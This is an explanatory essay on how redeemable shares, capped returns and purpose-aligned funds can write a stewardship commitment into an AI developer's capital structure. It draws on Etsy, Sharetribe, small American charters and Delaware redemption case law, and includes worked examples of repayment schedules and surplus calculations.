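# Redeemable shares and purpose-aligned funds: writing stewardship commitments into an AI company's capital structure

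## Why put a stewardship commitment into a company's shares

A stewardship commitment is a promise that a company will stay under the control of people bound to its purpose, who will neither sell it nor run it mainly for investors' gain. This promise is hard to keep for a company that needs a lot of outside money, because investors usually acquire votes with their stake and usually earn their return by selling that stake to somebody else. Redeemable shares and purpose-aligned funds are two ways to address this problem. A redeemable share is one that the company may or must buy back on terms it set when it issued the share. A purpose-aligned fund accepts limited returns, and little or no control, so that the company can keep its commitment. Most of the direct experience with both comes from small companies. The subject matters to developers of artificial intelligence (AI) because several of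 them have committed to a public mission while raising very large amounts of capital.

### What a share carries, and how venture capital uses it

A share ordinarily gives its holder votes, mainly for electing the directors who appoint and dismiss the chief executive; a claim on profits, through dividends or part of the proceeds if the company is sold; and the right to sell the share. A company can separate these rights by creating different classes of shares in its charter, the certificate of incorporation. Every share within a class carries the same rights. Thomas (2022), a legal scholar at New York University, explains in *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* that Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, lets a corporation issue classes with full votes, limited votes or none. In 2017 Snap, the maker of Snapchat, offered non-voting shares to the public and left its two founders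 in complete control, but the founders promised nothing about how they would use that control.

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies, knowing that many will fail and that a few large successes must cover the losses on the rest. They usually take preferred stock, which carries a liquidation preference, an amount its holders receive before common stockholders when the company is sold or wound up. The lead investor generally also expects a board seat. Young companies rarely have profits to distribute, so a fund makes its return by selling its shares, either to a larger company that buys the whole business or to the public after an initial public offering (IPO).

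The fund also typically has to return money to its own investors within ten years, which leaves about five to seven years for each company, according to the finance academic Aunnie Patton Power in an interview in Purpose Foundation's *Steward Ownership*. That deadline may be unrelated to the company's progress, so its investors may need a buyer when it is close to a discovery or to its best years of growth. A sale gives the votes to that buyer, and a public offering, unless the charter provides otherwise, gives them to anyone who buys shares.

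### Etsy

Thomas opens with Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, which has become the standard example. Etsy began in 2005 with a mission to make commerce more humane than at Amazon or eBay, and it attracted staff who accepted less than they could have earned elsewhere. It also took tens of millions of dollars in venture capital, which made an IPO almost inevitable. Etsy went public in April 2015 and was among the first companies to do so with a B Corp certification, according to NextBillion's *Etsy made mistakes* (2017). The nonprofit B Lab grants this private certification for social and environmental performance. Etsy's leaders said that the mission would survive going public.

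Two years later investors were complaining about weak sales growth. The board dismissed the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and replaced him with Josh Silverman, a board member and former eBay executive. Reuters' *E-commerce Site Etsy Names New CEO as Shares Plummet 14%* (2017) records the market's first reaction. Under Silverman the company cut its mission statement to "keep commerce human" and disbanded the team responsible for the mission. It let its B Corp certification lapse because renewal would have required it to change its legal form. Users also began to complain about mass-produced goods on the site.

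Thomas calculates that by September 2021 Etsy's share price had risen by more than 2,100 percent since Silverman's appointment, against 87 percent for the S&P 500 index. The shares have since lost much of that gain. Wallace (2026) reports in *Etsy (NYSE:ETSY) Stock* that Frederick Wilson, the venture capitalist who became Etsy's chairman in 2017, sold shares in October 2026 at an average of $91.39. That is less than half the price implied by Thomas's percentage, but still nearly nine times the price of about $10 on the day after the change of chief executive.

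Etsy was in trouble, a fact left out by those who tell the story as a plain case of investors ruining a good company. Fortune (2017) described it at the time as lovable and financially unstable, with Amazon moving into its market. NextBillion's commentary granted that Etsy had made mistakes but denied that social responsibility was one of them. Nobody can say what would have happened under Dickerson. Not every later change moved Etsy further from its mission. Wahba (2026), in *Etsy’s new CEO cracks down on AI listings*, describes a later chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, tightening the rules on AI listings while buyers start to come back. The case establishes only that once outsiders held the votes, the mission lasted as long as the board thought it was profitable, and those who had relied on it (the staff on lower wages, the sellers of handmade goods) had no say.

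### Why a duty to "balance" leaves a gap

Etsy avoided becoming a benefit corporation, a legal form that most US states now offer. Delaware's version, the public benefit corporation (PBC), is the most widely used. Directors of an ordinary company may take a social mission into account, but the PBC statute requires directors to balance the financial interests of the stockholders, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the company's charter. The company must report to stockholders on these matters at least every two years, and holders of at least two percent of the shares can sue the directors for failing to balance these interests.

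The duty helps a board that wants to keep its word. *A Great Start for an Incorruptible Company*, a note from the law firm Jason Wiener PC, points out that the duty is meant to protect directors who choose a buyer with the right values over a higher bidder. But the statute does not rank the three interests, so a board that discusses the mission carefully and then takes the highest bid may well have complied. Enforcement is also weak. Only stockholders can elect the directors or sue to enforce the duty, so the people with the most to gain from a sale choose the directors who balance the interests. Thomas cites a study in which only 8 percent of benefit corporations had produced the report that the law requires. Stockholders with enough votes can also end the company's PBC status.

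*Shared Code*, a note on the governance of AI companies from the research organisation the Collective Intelligence Project, briefly cites Etsy as a sign that PBC status may be too weak to lock in a company's values. That conclusion may be right, but Etsy is poor evidence for it because Etsy never became a PBC. Its case shows that a board answerable to ordinary investors may decline to adopt the form. The argument about how well PBC status protects a company's values after adoption rests on the wording of the statute and on who holds the votes.

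### Ries's argument for structure

Eric Ries's 2011 book *The Lean Startup* taught a generation of founders to build companies through quick experiments. In May 2026 he published *Incorruptible*, about how such companies lose their way. An excerpt, *I wrote the playbook that built Big Tech* (Ries, 2026), describes a scientist whose AI system could design new medicines and, in the wrong hands, new poisons. The researchers the scientist hoped to hire kept asking how he could guarantee that the company would not sell out, or what would happen if investors replaced him. He assumed that he would have control as chief executive. Ries thought the scientist was mistaken, and admits that he himself had taught founders to build something worth protecting but not how to protect it.

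He attributes this to what he calls financial gravity, the pull that holders of capital exert on everyone who depends on them, often without giving an order. Success makes it worse, because a valuable company is worth capturing. In the Thought Economics interview *Incorruptible*, he cites a study that found that only about 20 percent of founder chief executives at conventionally governed, venture-backed companies were still in the job three years after an IPO. He also cites FedMart, a discount retailer that paid high wages and capped its margins. It had forty stores in 1975. Its investors then ousted the founder, Sol Price, and by 1982 every store had closed.

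FedMart's investors destroyed their own property, which fits Ries's view that protecting a company's mission is good for returns. But Etsy's investors multiplied their money, which should trouble a founder who wants a stewardship commitment only because it will be profitable. The argument for such a commitment is stronger if it doesn't depend on returns. Some promises are worth keeping even when breaking them would be profitable, and those are the ones that need to be legally binding.

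Ries proposes what he calls a "spiritual holding company", a separate body with legal power to guard the mission, such as the foundation that controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. In ImpactAlpha's *From lean startups to spiritual holding companies*, he says he had a small part in designing the trust that appoints directors at the AI developer Anthropic. He relies heavily on the claim that companies controlled by foundations have a 60 percent chance of reaching their fiftieth year, compared with 10 percent for conventional companies. Some of that gap may come from selection. Grundfos, a pump maker that Ries holds up as a model, was thirty years old when its founder handed it to a foundation, and a business that has already lasted thirty years is much more likely to reach fifty than a new one. Ries also told Currie, in *Mission control*, that mission-driven companies have faster revenue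 growth. By contrast, the Purpose Foundation, which campaigns for the same structures, summarises the Danish research as showing that foundation-owned companies have similar financial performance to other companies, with steadier profits but slower sales growth. The foundation-owned companies are mostly established European firms, so the figures are at best indirect evidence about a young company that depends on venture capital.

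### The two principles of steward-ownership

The general name for what Ries describes is steward-ownership, in which votes stay with people tied to the company's purpose and profits serve that purpose. Manelli, Pek and colleagues write in *Beyond Ownership As Usual* that its two principles are the separation of control rights from economic rights and an "asset lock" that prevents shareholders from taking the company's resources for themselves. The Purpose Foundation calls the same principles self-determination and purpose orientation. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a trust run by ten stewards holds 93 percent of the votes, while a charitable foundation holds 92 percent of the shares that carry economic rights. The practice goes back at least to the foundation that took over the German optics company Zeiss after its founder died in 1888. Later examples include Bosch, Novo Nordisk,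 the British retailer John Lewis and some of today's start-ups. The name dates only from 2015, when the people who coined it set up the Purpose Foundation to promote it.

Thomas is sceptical of the second principle, that "profits serve purpose". It seems to him more rhetoric than rule, since steward-owned companies reinvest their profits, repay investors or give money away, as any corporation might. He finds the rule about control more distinctive. His objection is stronger where the second principle is only a slogan than where a company's legal documents limit what an investor can receive. The Purpose Foundation does ask for such limits, allowing investors to earn a return provided that their claim is limited in time, amount or influence. Triodos, a Dutch bank that has examined the model, cautions that steward-ownership protects whatever mission a company has, including brewing beer at Carlsberg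 and making luxury watches at Rolex, and that it does not shield the company from its competitors.

### Limiting the return as well as the vote

Ries's online community shares a model charter that roughly keeps the votes away from investors, by giving a mission guardian a director who can outvote the rest of the board. Jason Wiener PC, which has long used similar devices, thinks such clauses may fail if investors get paid only when the company is sold or goes public. Those investors still want the highest valuation as fast as possible, and the managers who need the next round of funding know it. The firm advises changing the investment terms so that investors can earn their return from a company that keeps operating profitably. This is a practitioner's judgement without data behind it, but it follows from how venture funds make their money.

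Redeemable shares fix in advance how the investment ends. Suppose an investor pays $1 million for 5 percent of a company that is later worth $2 billion. Leaving aside later share issues, an ordinary stake would sell for $100 million, which gives the investor a strong reason to press for a sale. If the shares are instead redeemable with a return cap (the most an investor can receive on a share) of five times the price paid, a multiple Thomas gives as an example, the investor gets at most $5 million, however high the valuation. Sharetribe, a Finnish software company that moved to steward-ownership in 2018, uses its annual profits to gradually buy back investors' shares at a preset price. Its investors have no votes, and a foundation holds a golden share that lets it veto fundamental changes.

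Such terms are of little use to an ordinary venture fund, which needs its rare $100 million results to pay for its failures. Purpose-aligned funds supply the money instead. People around the Purpose Foundation started two, Purpose Ventures in 2017 for start-ups and Purpose Evergreen Capital in 2018 for more established businesses, and invested alongside others partly to learn which terms would work. Some purpose-aligned funds are evergreen. They have no fixed end date and reinvest the money they get back, so the ten-year deadline doesn't apply. According to Triodos, the Purpose Foundation counts more than 250 million euros invested in steward-owned companies so far. That is well under 0.1% of the $612 billion that the Collective Intelligence Project gives for venture investment worldwide in 2021 alone.

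The same organisation has proposed capped returns specifically for technology companies. Collective Intelligence Project's *Building The CI Corporation*, an early brief, argues that venture capital favours fast-growing software businesses that need few assets, and serves science, infrastructure and public goods badly. It lists AI research among the kinds of work that need a better organisational structure. Under the proposal, a company that issues shares would at the same time write a matching call option, and would later buy the shares back at the agreed price. The wording is loose, because the brief describes the company as "required" to buy, whereas a call option only gives it the right to. An obligation would ordinarily take a put right, which lets the holder make the company buy. The choice between the two determines who bears the risk that the company lacks the money for the buyback.

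The brief rates eleven financing and ownership models for readiness on a scale from 1 (least) to 9 (most). Capped returns score 2, tied for lowest with a scheme for giving away windfall profits. Foundation ownership and purpose trusts score 7, and benefit corporations and cooperatives score 9. The brief does not explain the individual scores, and a 2 looks low for a model that Sharetribe and a few other small companies had adopted by 2018. The score is easier to understand for large technology companies. *Shared Code* observes that a company under a purpose trust usually needs positive cash flow before it can take on debt or equity, and that most frontier AI developers had yet to break even. Redeemable shares face a similar obstacle, since a company that still spends more than it earns has no profits with which to buy them back.

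## How a redeemable share pays its investor and ends

A company without profits can still sell redeemable shares if the terms put off repayment until it has some. Two small American companies, Ziel and Creative Action Network, wrote such terms into their charters in 2018. Ziel makes clothing on demand, and Creative Action Network sells posters, clothes and household goods with designs by artists who support good causes. Thomas read both charters and found that they used much the same structure. His figures are examples from companies far smaller than any large AI developer, but they show what a redemption clause has to specify.

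### From issue to cancellation

The investor buys preferred stock at the issue price. The stock carries no ordinary vote, but the company needs its holders' approval for some major steps. The company redeems no shares during a waiting period, which in these charters runs to a date such as the fifth anniversary of incorporation. Because that date depends on the company's age rather than the investment's, someone who buys shares in a three-year-old company waits only two years.

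Investors may receive dividends before their shares are redeemed. Ziel's preferred holders get a proportional part of any dividends the directors declare. Creative Action Network owes its holders a percentage of post-tax earnings once annual revenue reaches a milestone, but only until a set date and up to a set amount. A cap on the redemption price limits only what investors get for giving up the share, so unless the charter counts dividends towards the cap, their total return may exceed it.

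Redemption can start with the company's call right, the holder's put right or a schedule fixed in advance. The two charters use the holder's request or a schedule, so investors need not wait for the company to decide to redeem. But the charters fund redemption only from a percentage of the company's post-tax earnings, such as 30 percent. If a holder asks for the full price in a year when earnings are low, the payment is limited to 30 percent of those earnings, and company law may reduce it further.

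The redemption price is a multiple of the issue price, such as five times, regardless of what an outside buyer would offer. Creative Action Network keeps paying at the same rate until it has bought back every share. Ziel keeps its rate the same only until a set date, such as the tenth anniversary of its incorporation, and then puts all its post-tax earnings towards redemption until the holder has no shares left.

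The company then cancels the share, so nobody holds that claim on the company any longer, and the earnings that were going to the investor stay in the business. In an ordinary venture exit, by contrast, a buyer pays the investor and takes over the claim. Neither charter restricts transfers of preferred stock, so an investor who wants to leave sooner can sell the share, but the buyer gets the same capped claim and must also wait for redemption. If the company is sold or wound up before redemption, the shares carry a liquidation preference equal to a specified multiple of their purchase price.

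The charters also limit what insiders can earn from their shares. The voting common stock generally earns no dividends, and when its holder leaves, the company must take it back at par value, usually a fraction of a cent. Directors and employees can also receive non-voting common stock. Its dividends cannot exceed a percentage, such as 10 percent, of everything the company has earned since incorporation, and they can be paid only if preferred holders receive dividends too. This prevents managers from paying themselves dividends while investors get none, but it doesn't prevent them from raising their own salaries.

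### Five times the money, on time and late

Suppose a hypothetical AI company sells $10 million of these shares on the day it incorporates, with a return cap of five times, so it will owe the holders $50 million. It makes no profit for five years, then earns $20 million a year after tax from year 6. Under Ziel's terms, it pays holders $6 million a year in years 6 to 10, a total of $30 million. In year 11, it uses all $20 million of its earnings to redeem the remaining shares. The investors have earned about 20 percent a year, the interest rate at which a bank account opened with $10 million would have funded the same payments.

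Under Creative Action Network's terms, the company would keep paying $6 million a year and finish in year 14, and the investors would still earn about 19 percent a year. So when profits come on time, Ziel's switch to full earnings ends the arrangement three years sooner but adds less than one percentage point to the return.

Now suppose that the profits start five years late.

| Source of the money | Profits from year 6 | Profits from year 11 | No profits |
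|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of earnings, then all earnings after year 10 (Ziel) | Ends in year 11; about 20% a year | Ends in year 13; about 15% a year | Investors receive nothing |
| 30% of earnings throughout (Creative Action Network) | Ends in year 14; about 19% a year | Ends in year 19; about 12% a year | Investors receive nothing |

The investors get $50 million in both late cases, but they wait longer for it and their annual return falls. Ziel's switch now adds about three percentage points to that return. The extra return comes from the company, which has reached year 11 without earning anything and must then hand over all its earnings for its first two profitable years and half its earnings in the third. An AI developer in that position would probably want the money for its next model.

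If profits never come, neither charter's schedule produces a payment, and the company has not defaulted on anything. The investors keep shares that nobody will redeem. Their liquidation preference helps only if somebody buys the company or money is left after creditors are paid. An ordinary venture investor is in a better position and can do very well from a company that has never made a profit, because a buyer will pay for the profits it expects.

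The multiple has to cover such failures. Juho Makkonen, the chief executive of Sharetribe, works through the arithmetic in Resilience's *Steward-Ownership is Capitalism 2.0* (2018). If a fund puts equal amounts into ten companies and four pay nothing, the other six must each pay the full cap of five times for the fund to get three times its money back. A cap that may look high for one successful company therefore gives the fund a much lower average return.

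The charters have one weakness that the example does not show. Managers have a lot of influence over "post-tax earnings". An AI company that spends every spare dollar on computing power reports no earnings and owes its investors nothing that year. This need not be dishonest, since the spending may serve the mission very well. But the total owed does not grow while the investors wait, so delay costs the company nothing directly, and the investors cannot vote out the people who decide on the spending.

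### Who bears the delay under other terms

A fixed multiple puts most of the risk of delay on the investor, while a fixed annual return puts it on the company. Suppose the invented company had promised 20 percent a year, compounded, instead of five times the price. If profits start in year 6, it pays about $51 million in total, almost the same as under the cap. If they start in year 11, the total rises to about $106 million, and the company needs all its earnings to finish paying in year 16. If they start in year 14, it never finishes, because by then it owes more than $100 million and the return due each year is larger than the $20 million it earns.

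Real agreements of this kind use much lower rates. *Sharetribe*, Doughnut Economics Action Lab's case study of that company, also describes Haferkater, a German food franchise whose founders offered customers 8.5 percent a year over seven years to help finance its move to steward-ownership. The campaign reached its €3.5 million target in three months. At 8.5 percent, compounded, $10 million becomes about $18 million after seven years and $27 million after twelve, so a five-year delay is expensive but unlikely to be ruinous. Investors who will accept that rate from a business with shops and customers are less likely to accept it from a research company that may never sell anything.

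Other instruments tie payments to the company's performance. Performance Aligned Stock does this with redeemable shares, and the demand dividend, which Makkonen credits as the inspiration for Sharetribe's terms, does it with debt. The company pays a percentage of its revenue, or in some agreements of its free cash flow, until the investor has received an agreed multiple of the investment. If the invented company has revenue of $100 million a year from year 6 and pays out 6 percent, investors receive $6 million a year whether or not it makes a profit. They wait only if revenue is late, and they earn about 19 percent a year even if profits come five years late. By then, however, the company has paid out $30 million without making a profit, and that money must come from its reserves or from the next investor.

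Managers can also reduce revenue less easily than profit, which they can lower by spending more, so these terms partly address the problem of managers' influence. They suit a business with steady sales and a good margin. An AI developer may have large revenue for years before it breaks even, and every payment to early investors before then leaves less to spend on computing.

Finally, a company can buy shares back at their market value, with no cap. If the $10 million bought a tenth of the hypothetical company, and outside investors later value the whole company at $500 million, the buyback costs $50 million, the same as under the cap. If they value it at $5 billion, the buyback costs $500 million, or 25 years of earnings. Late profits usually lower the valuation, so the holder bears much of the cost of a delay by receiving a lower price. The company has to pay more as its valuation rises,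 and may have to pay long before any profits arrive.

Buybacks are already common among private technology companies. Carta's *Tender-offer activity reaches a four-year high* distinguishes buybacks, in which the company acquires the shares, from secondary sales, in which an outside buyer does. Bloomberg's *Revolut Debuts Buyback in Latest Move to Stay Private for Longer* (2025) describes an offer by the financial technology company Revolut to repurchase up to 10 percent of its shares, with priority for early investors. Such an offer can help a company stay private for a few more years. But it does little for a stewardship commitment if the buyback price follows the company's valuation, because every remaining investor still gains from the highest possible valuation.

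### Sharetribe's four classes of shares

Sharetribe sells software for building online marketplaces, mostly to small businesses. It is the best-documented example of a company operating under a fixed multiple for several years. Makkonen and Antti Virolainen founded it in Helsinki in 2011 and took venture capital in 2013 and 2014. By 2017 it had 15 employees, an unfinished second product and too little money to complete it. Its investors saw a bigger opportunity in large corporate customers, while the founders wanted to keep serving small ones.

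In *Steward Ownership made us coherent*, Kazanjian (2025) used company records and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Neither of the existing investors would put money in on capped terms. One managed a pension fund and needed a later funding round to buy it out. The other was investing private wealth and could have been more flexible, but wanted the same terms as the pension fund. The staff, who held options that would have paid out on a sale, were easier to persuade. One told Kazanjian that giving up a possible fortune had mattered, but that "it wasn't like we were going to be unicorns anyway", a unicorn being a start-up worth more than $1 billion. Accepting the cap at Sharetribe meant giving up little, because hardly anyone expected to exceed it. Investors and staff at a leading AI developer may expect to exceed it many times over, so they would be giving up much more.

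The new structure had four classes of shares, which Purpose Economy's *Sharetribe Oy Case Study* sets out in detail.

| Class | Holder | What it carries | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | People working at the company | Votes, no profits | The holder gives it up on leaving, for one cent |
| B | Purpose Foundation (one share) | A veto over changes to the structure | It remains |
| C | Investors | Payments that add up to €100 a share, no votes or dividends | The company buys it back from 40% of annual profits |
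| D | Founders and early employees | A capped payment, no votes | The company buys it back, mostly after the C-shares |

Purpose published the case study, its foundation holds the veto, and its fund was the first large investor. The case study's description of the terms agrees closely with Kazanjian's, but its favourable assessment of them is not independent.

In spring 2018 Sharetribe issued 56,120 new C-shares at €20 each, raising €1.12 million. Purpose Ventures bought 10,000 of them for €200,000, and people investing through a crowdfunding site bought most of the rest. Business Finland, a government agency, added €929,000 in research loans. The shareholders had approved the new structure in March, to take effect only if the funding round succeeded, which it did on 17 May.

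Sharetribe used €410,000, more than a third of the new investors' money, to buy most of the earlier investors' shares, and converted the rest into C-shares. Purpose Economy describes this payment as only the return of the original investment, whereas Kazanjian reports a plan to pay the original cost plus 8 percent a year. In either case, the venture investors exited without the large profit they had taken the risk for. They agreed partly because the company was growing too slowly to make one likely.

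The company repays the C-shares first. It uses 40 percent of each year's profits to return €20 a share to the 2018 investors. It then pays the old investors until their remaining shares have received the same amount, and after that pays all C-holders in proportion until each share has received €100. D-holders get nothing until every investor has recovered their original investment. They then receive 10 percent of profits, rising to 40 percent once the last C-share has been redeemed. When the D-shares have been redeemed too, only the votes and the veto remain, and the company keeps all its profits.

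Two features of Sharetribe's structure address weaknesses in the American charters. The company pays no dividends, so a C-holder can receive at most €100 from it. The D-shares give the founders a reason not to delay repayment. Makkonen calculated that he and Virolainen were each due about €1.9 million before tax, based on the salaries they had given up and the annual return that investors would earn if the company redeemed all their shares. They receive most of this only after the investors have been paid out. Employees pointed out in 2017 that managers could still divert profits by inflating salaries or investing in a shell company. The founders agreed that this was possible, but they capped salaries at market rates and relied on the structure to remove most of the incentive.

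Sharetribe aims to redeem all its C-shares within ten years. If any are still outstanding after that, it must redeem them at once from its free cash flow, refinance them, or put 100 percent of its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) towards them every year until they are gone. In practice, a company cannot pay out all of its EBITDA, because tax, interest and new equipment have to come from the same money. The difference between EBITDA and the cash available would be small at a software firm like Sharetribe but enormous at an AI developer that spends billions on chips, so an AI developer copying this clause should use a different measure.

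### How Sharetribe's repayment has gone

In 2018 Makkonen hoped to redeem all the redeemable shares within six or seven years. He supported this with a scenario by the impact investor Aner Ben-Ami, in which a company's revenue grows from $1 million to $10 million in seven years and its EBITDA reaches $1.5 million. Sharetribe expected to grow faster.

It grew much more slowly. Purpose Economy put Sharetribe's revenue at €1.8 million in 2021, when the company had just finished its first profitable year. Revenue then fell for two and a half years while the company bet everything on rebuilding its product, the chief executive writes in *Sharetribe is profitable again* (Makkonen, 2025). The company fell below break-even and took out a loan. By the end of 2023 it was losing about €40,000 a month and he was preparing for layoffs. New pricing and a successful launch made the company profitable again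 in April 2024, without any layoffs.

The C-shares worked as intended during those years. Investors were due forty percent of profit, so the company owed them nothing while it was losing money, and they had no votes with which to force a sale. Makkonen believes that venture capitalists would have sold the business or stopped its product development. Nobody can check that, and he has an obvious interest in the answer, but a lender with fixed repayments would certainly have made the decline harder to survive. This flexibility meant that the investors had to wait years for payment.

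Makkonen (2025), in *Sharetribe becomes a democratically governed company*, reported that in October 2025 the company had a profit margin above 10 percent, revenue growing by about 30 percent for the second year running, and confidence that its investors would get their capped returns. Neither of his two posts mentions the company buying back any of the shares it sold in 2018.

The buybacks will probably take a long time. Redeeming those 56,120 shares at €100 each costs €5.6 million. At 40 percent of profits, Sharetribe needs to earn about €14 million to pay for them, before counting the old investors' converted shares. Doughnut Economics Action Lab puts revenue at $2.7 million a year and gives 2028 as the target for completing the buybacks. If revenue reached $3.5 million in 2025, continues to grow by 30 percent a year, and yields a steady profit of 10 percent, then 40 percent of the profits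 from 2025 through 2028 would come to less than $1 million. Unless margins rise a great deal, the company will reach its deadline with most of the shares outstanding and will have to refinance them or fall back on its EBITDA.

The investors may still do reasonably well. If they receive the whole €100 in 2033, they will have earned about 11 percent a year, or about 8 percent if they receive it in 2038. Repayment in six or seven years, as Makkonen hoped in 2018, would have earned them 26 to 31 percent a year.

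## When the law lets a company buy back its shares

An investor waiting for a redemption has a weaker claim than a lender waiting for repayment. A lender can sue over a missed loan payment, collect from the company's assets and perhaps push the company into bankruptcy, but a company that misses a redemption date may have done nothing wrong. Shareholders are owners, who rank behind creditors under company law, so a company may not pay them money that it needs to pay its debts. This limit applies even to a put right, however firmly the charter words it.

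### What counts as surplus

Section 151(b) of Delaware's corporation law allows a company to issue shares that are redeemable at its own option, at the holder's option or when a specified event occurs. The company may pay for them in cash, property or securities (Delaware Code, *Stock and Dividends*). After any redemption, it must still have at least one share outstanding with full voting powers. A steward-owned company can meet this requirement as long as somebody holds its voting stock.

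Section 160 bars a company from buying or redeeming its shares if its capital is already impaired or if the payment would impair it. With one exception, the company can therefore spend only its surplus. Surplus is net assets minus capital, and net assets are total assets minus total liabilities. "Capital" is a legal figure here and may be much less than investors have paid in. If all the shares have a par value, which is often a fraction of a cent per share, capital can be as low as their total par value. If they have no par value, capital is everything the buyers paid, unless the board decides in time that only part of the money counts.

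The hypothetical AI company from earlier sold $10 million of redeemable preferred stock, with returns capped at five times the investment. Suppose the holders may now demand the whole $50 million at once. The shares have no par value, so all $10 million counts as capital, and the capital behind the common stock is too small to matter.

| | On the books | After revaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $100 million | $150 million |
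| Total liabilities | $60 million | $60 million |
| Net assets | $40 million | $90 million |
| Capital | $10 million | $10 million |
| Surplus | $30 million | $80 million |
| Cash (part of total assets) | $15 million | $15 million |

On its books, the company has a surplus of $30 million and can redeem at most three fifths of what the holders want. Under an exception, a company may also redeem shares out of capital if they rank ahead of another class for dividends or in a liquidation, provided that it retires them and reduces its capital. The liquidation preferences in the Ziel and Creative Action Network charters would meet the ranking condition. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 244. Reduction of capital* (2012), the board can make the reduction by resolution, using the capital that the redeemed shares represent. That brings the total to $40 million and leaves the company with assets of $60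 million against debts of $60 million. The company cannot redeem more, because its remaining assets must be enough to pay its debts after a reduction of capital. The exception adds less for most start-ups, since they set a tiny par value and nearly all their net assets are already surplus.

Another rule in section 160 supports a return cap. While a company has the right to redeem a share at a set price, it may not buy that share for more. The board therefore cannot pay a favoured investor a higher market price for capped shares that the company could redeem. The rule covers only shares that the company has the right to redeem, which is a reason to include that right even if the company expects shareholders to start the redemption.

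Directors who wilfully or negligently approve an unlawful redemption are also personally liable for six years for the full amount, plus interest. The statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on carefully chosen experts, so a board in doubt will usually ask for a professional opinion on its surplus.

The table's right-hand column shows the effect such an opinion can have. A balance sheet often records assets at what the company paid for them, which may be far below their present value. In 1996 Smith's Food & Drug Centers, a supermarket chain, took on heavy debt and bought back half its shares at $36 each as part of a merger. Its balance sheet then showed a deficit of more than $100 million, and a stockholder, Larry Klang, sued. But the investment bank Houlihan Lokey had valued the business at $1.8 billion, net of current liabilities. The bank subtracted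 $1.46 billion of long-term debt and put the equity at about $346 million, well above the par value of the stock.

In *Klang v. Smith's Food & Drug Centers*, Chief Justice Veasey (1997) held for the Delaware Supreme Court that a board may revalue assets and liabilities to find a surplus. The board must act in good faith, rely on acceptable data, and use methods it reasonably believes reflect present values, and the result must not be so far off as to amount to fraud. He reasoned that a company can borrow against an unrealised gain and its creditors can claim it. If the hypothetical company's software is worth $50 million more than its books show, its surplus rises to $80 million, and section 160 no longer prevents it from redeeming all the shares.

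### Surplus is not cash

The hypothetical company still has only $15 million in cash, and it may need that for salaries. ThoughtWorks, a Chicago software consultancy, had the same problem for years. In April 2000, funds advised by SV Investment Partners paid $26.6 million for its preferred stock. Both sides expected an IPO within a year or two. If there was no IPO, the charter let the investors demand, after five years, that the company redeem their shares out of "funds legally available". The redemption price included a compounded 9 percent annual dividend.

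By 2005 the price was about $43 million. ThoughtWorks had few assets apart from its programmers, its cash flow was erratic, and the largest loan on offer was $20 million. It offered the investors $12.8 million for all their shares, and they refused. From 2006 the board met its advisers every quarter to work out what it could afford. Over sixteen quarters it redeemed $4.1 million of stock, while the amount the investors claimed grew to $66.9 million. Their expert estimated the company's surplus at $68 million to $137 million, and they asked the court to order payment in full.

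The investors lost *SV Investment Partners, LLC, et al. v. Thoughtworks, Inc*. Vice Chancellor Laster (2010), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, distinguished "funds" from surplus. He took "funds" to mean cash, or whatever the company could readily sell or borrow against to get it. Such funds are "legally available" only if the payment complies with section 160 and with an older, judge-made rule against redemptions that would make the company insolvent. A company can have a large surplus and still be insolvent because it cannot pay its bills on time. The best evidence of what ThoughtWorks could pay was its search for finance. It had approached seventy sources and found a loan that would have provided about $23 million for redemptions, on condition that the holders gave up all their preferred stock. The investors had declined.

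Leaving "funds legally available" out of the charter would not have helped the investors, because courts read a similar limit into any redemption clause. But Laster's definition of the phrase is less settled than it may look. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result in 2011, but Richards, Layton & Finger's *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc* (2012) notes that the court did not decide whether the phrase means the same as surplus. The court found that the investors had not proved their case even under their own reading.

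To overturn a board's figure, an investor has to prove bad faith, unreliable methods or an error so large that it amounts to fraud. This standard comes from Klang, where it protected a board that wanted to pay. It also protected the ThoughtWorks board, which said it could not pay.

Laster observed that the investors could have bought convertible debt, which comes due whatever the company's finances, or negotiated stronger remedies. He quoted model terms from the National Venture Capital Association under which unpaid holders receive a one-year note and elect a majority of the board until the company pays them. Another common remedy is a drag-along right, which lets an investor force the other stockholders to join a sale of the company. A steward-owned company can hardly offer board control or a forced sale, since its stewardship commitment is meant to prevent both. A purpose-aligned fund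 that gives up these remedies is in much the same position as ThoughtWorks's investors.

The note would fit better. It makes the holder a creditor without votes, and section 160 lets a company pay with a note if doing so does not impair its capital at the time. But the company then owes a debt, and an unpaid creditor may eventually force the sale that the stewards wanted to avoid.

### What directors may do to pay, and to stay in control

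A redemption that complies with the statute and the charter may still breach the directors' duty of loyalty, which Delaware courts apply as a separate test of a board's actions.

The private equity firm Oak Hill invested $150 million in the internet advertising business Oversee.net in 2008, through a holding company called ODN. It acquired a majority of the votes in 2009 and could demand its money back from February 2013 onward. Frederick Hsu, a co-founder, later sued. Laster (2017), in *The Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding Corporation*, had to take his allegations as true because the case was at its first stage. Hsu alleged that the company stopped investing in growth in 2011, sold two of its four lines of business and let its cash build up to $50 million, then spent $45 million of it on Oak Hill's shares in March 2013. Three officers would receive bonuses once redemptions reached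 $75 million. They had earlier estimated that the company needed a cash reserve of $10 million, but the finance chief now told the board's committee that $2 million was enough.

In 2014 ODN sold its main business for $40 million and redeemed another $40 million of shares. It also sold a shopping website for $600,000, four years after buying it for $17 million. Annual revenue fell from $141 million in 2011 to $11 million in 2015.

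Laster held that both redemptions complied with the statute. Hsu argued that the company should have treated the preferred stock as a $150 million liability, as it did on its balance sheet under accounting rules. That would have turned its surplus into a $60 million deficit. Laster disagreed, because a redemption right does not make its holder a creditor, even after the redemption falls due. But he let the claim for disloyalty proceed against Oak Hill and nearly all the individual defendants. Directors must try to increase the company's long-term value for its stockholders as a whole. A holder's special right to redemption is contractual, and directors must not run the company to maximise the value of that right at the other stockholders' expense.

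He also wrote that even an iron-clad contract leaves directors some discretion, which should worry anyone relying on a put right. His reason was "efficient breach", the idea that breaking a contract and accepting the consequences sometimes costs less than performing it. *Delaware's Most Recent Thinking on the Preferred-Common Conflict* (2017), a memo on the decision, takes this to mean that ODN's directors had to consider whether breaking the promise to Oak Hill would have been better for the company in the long term.

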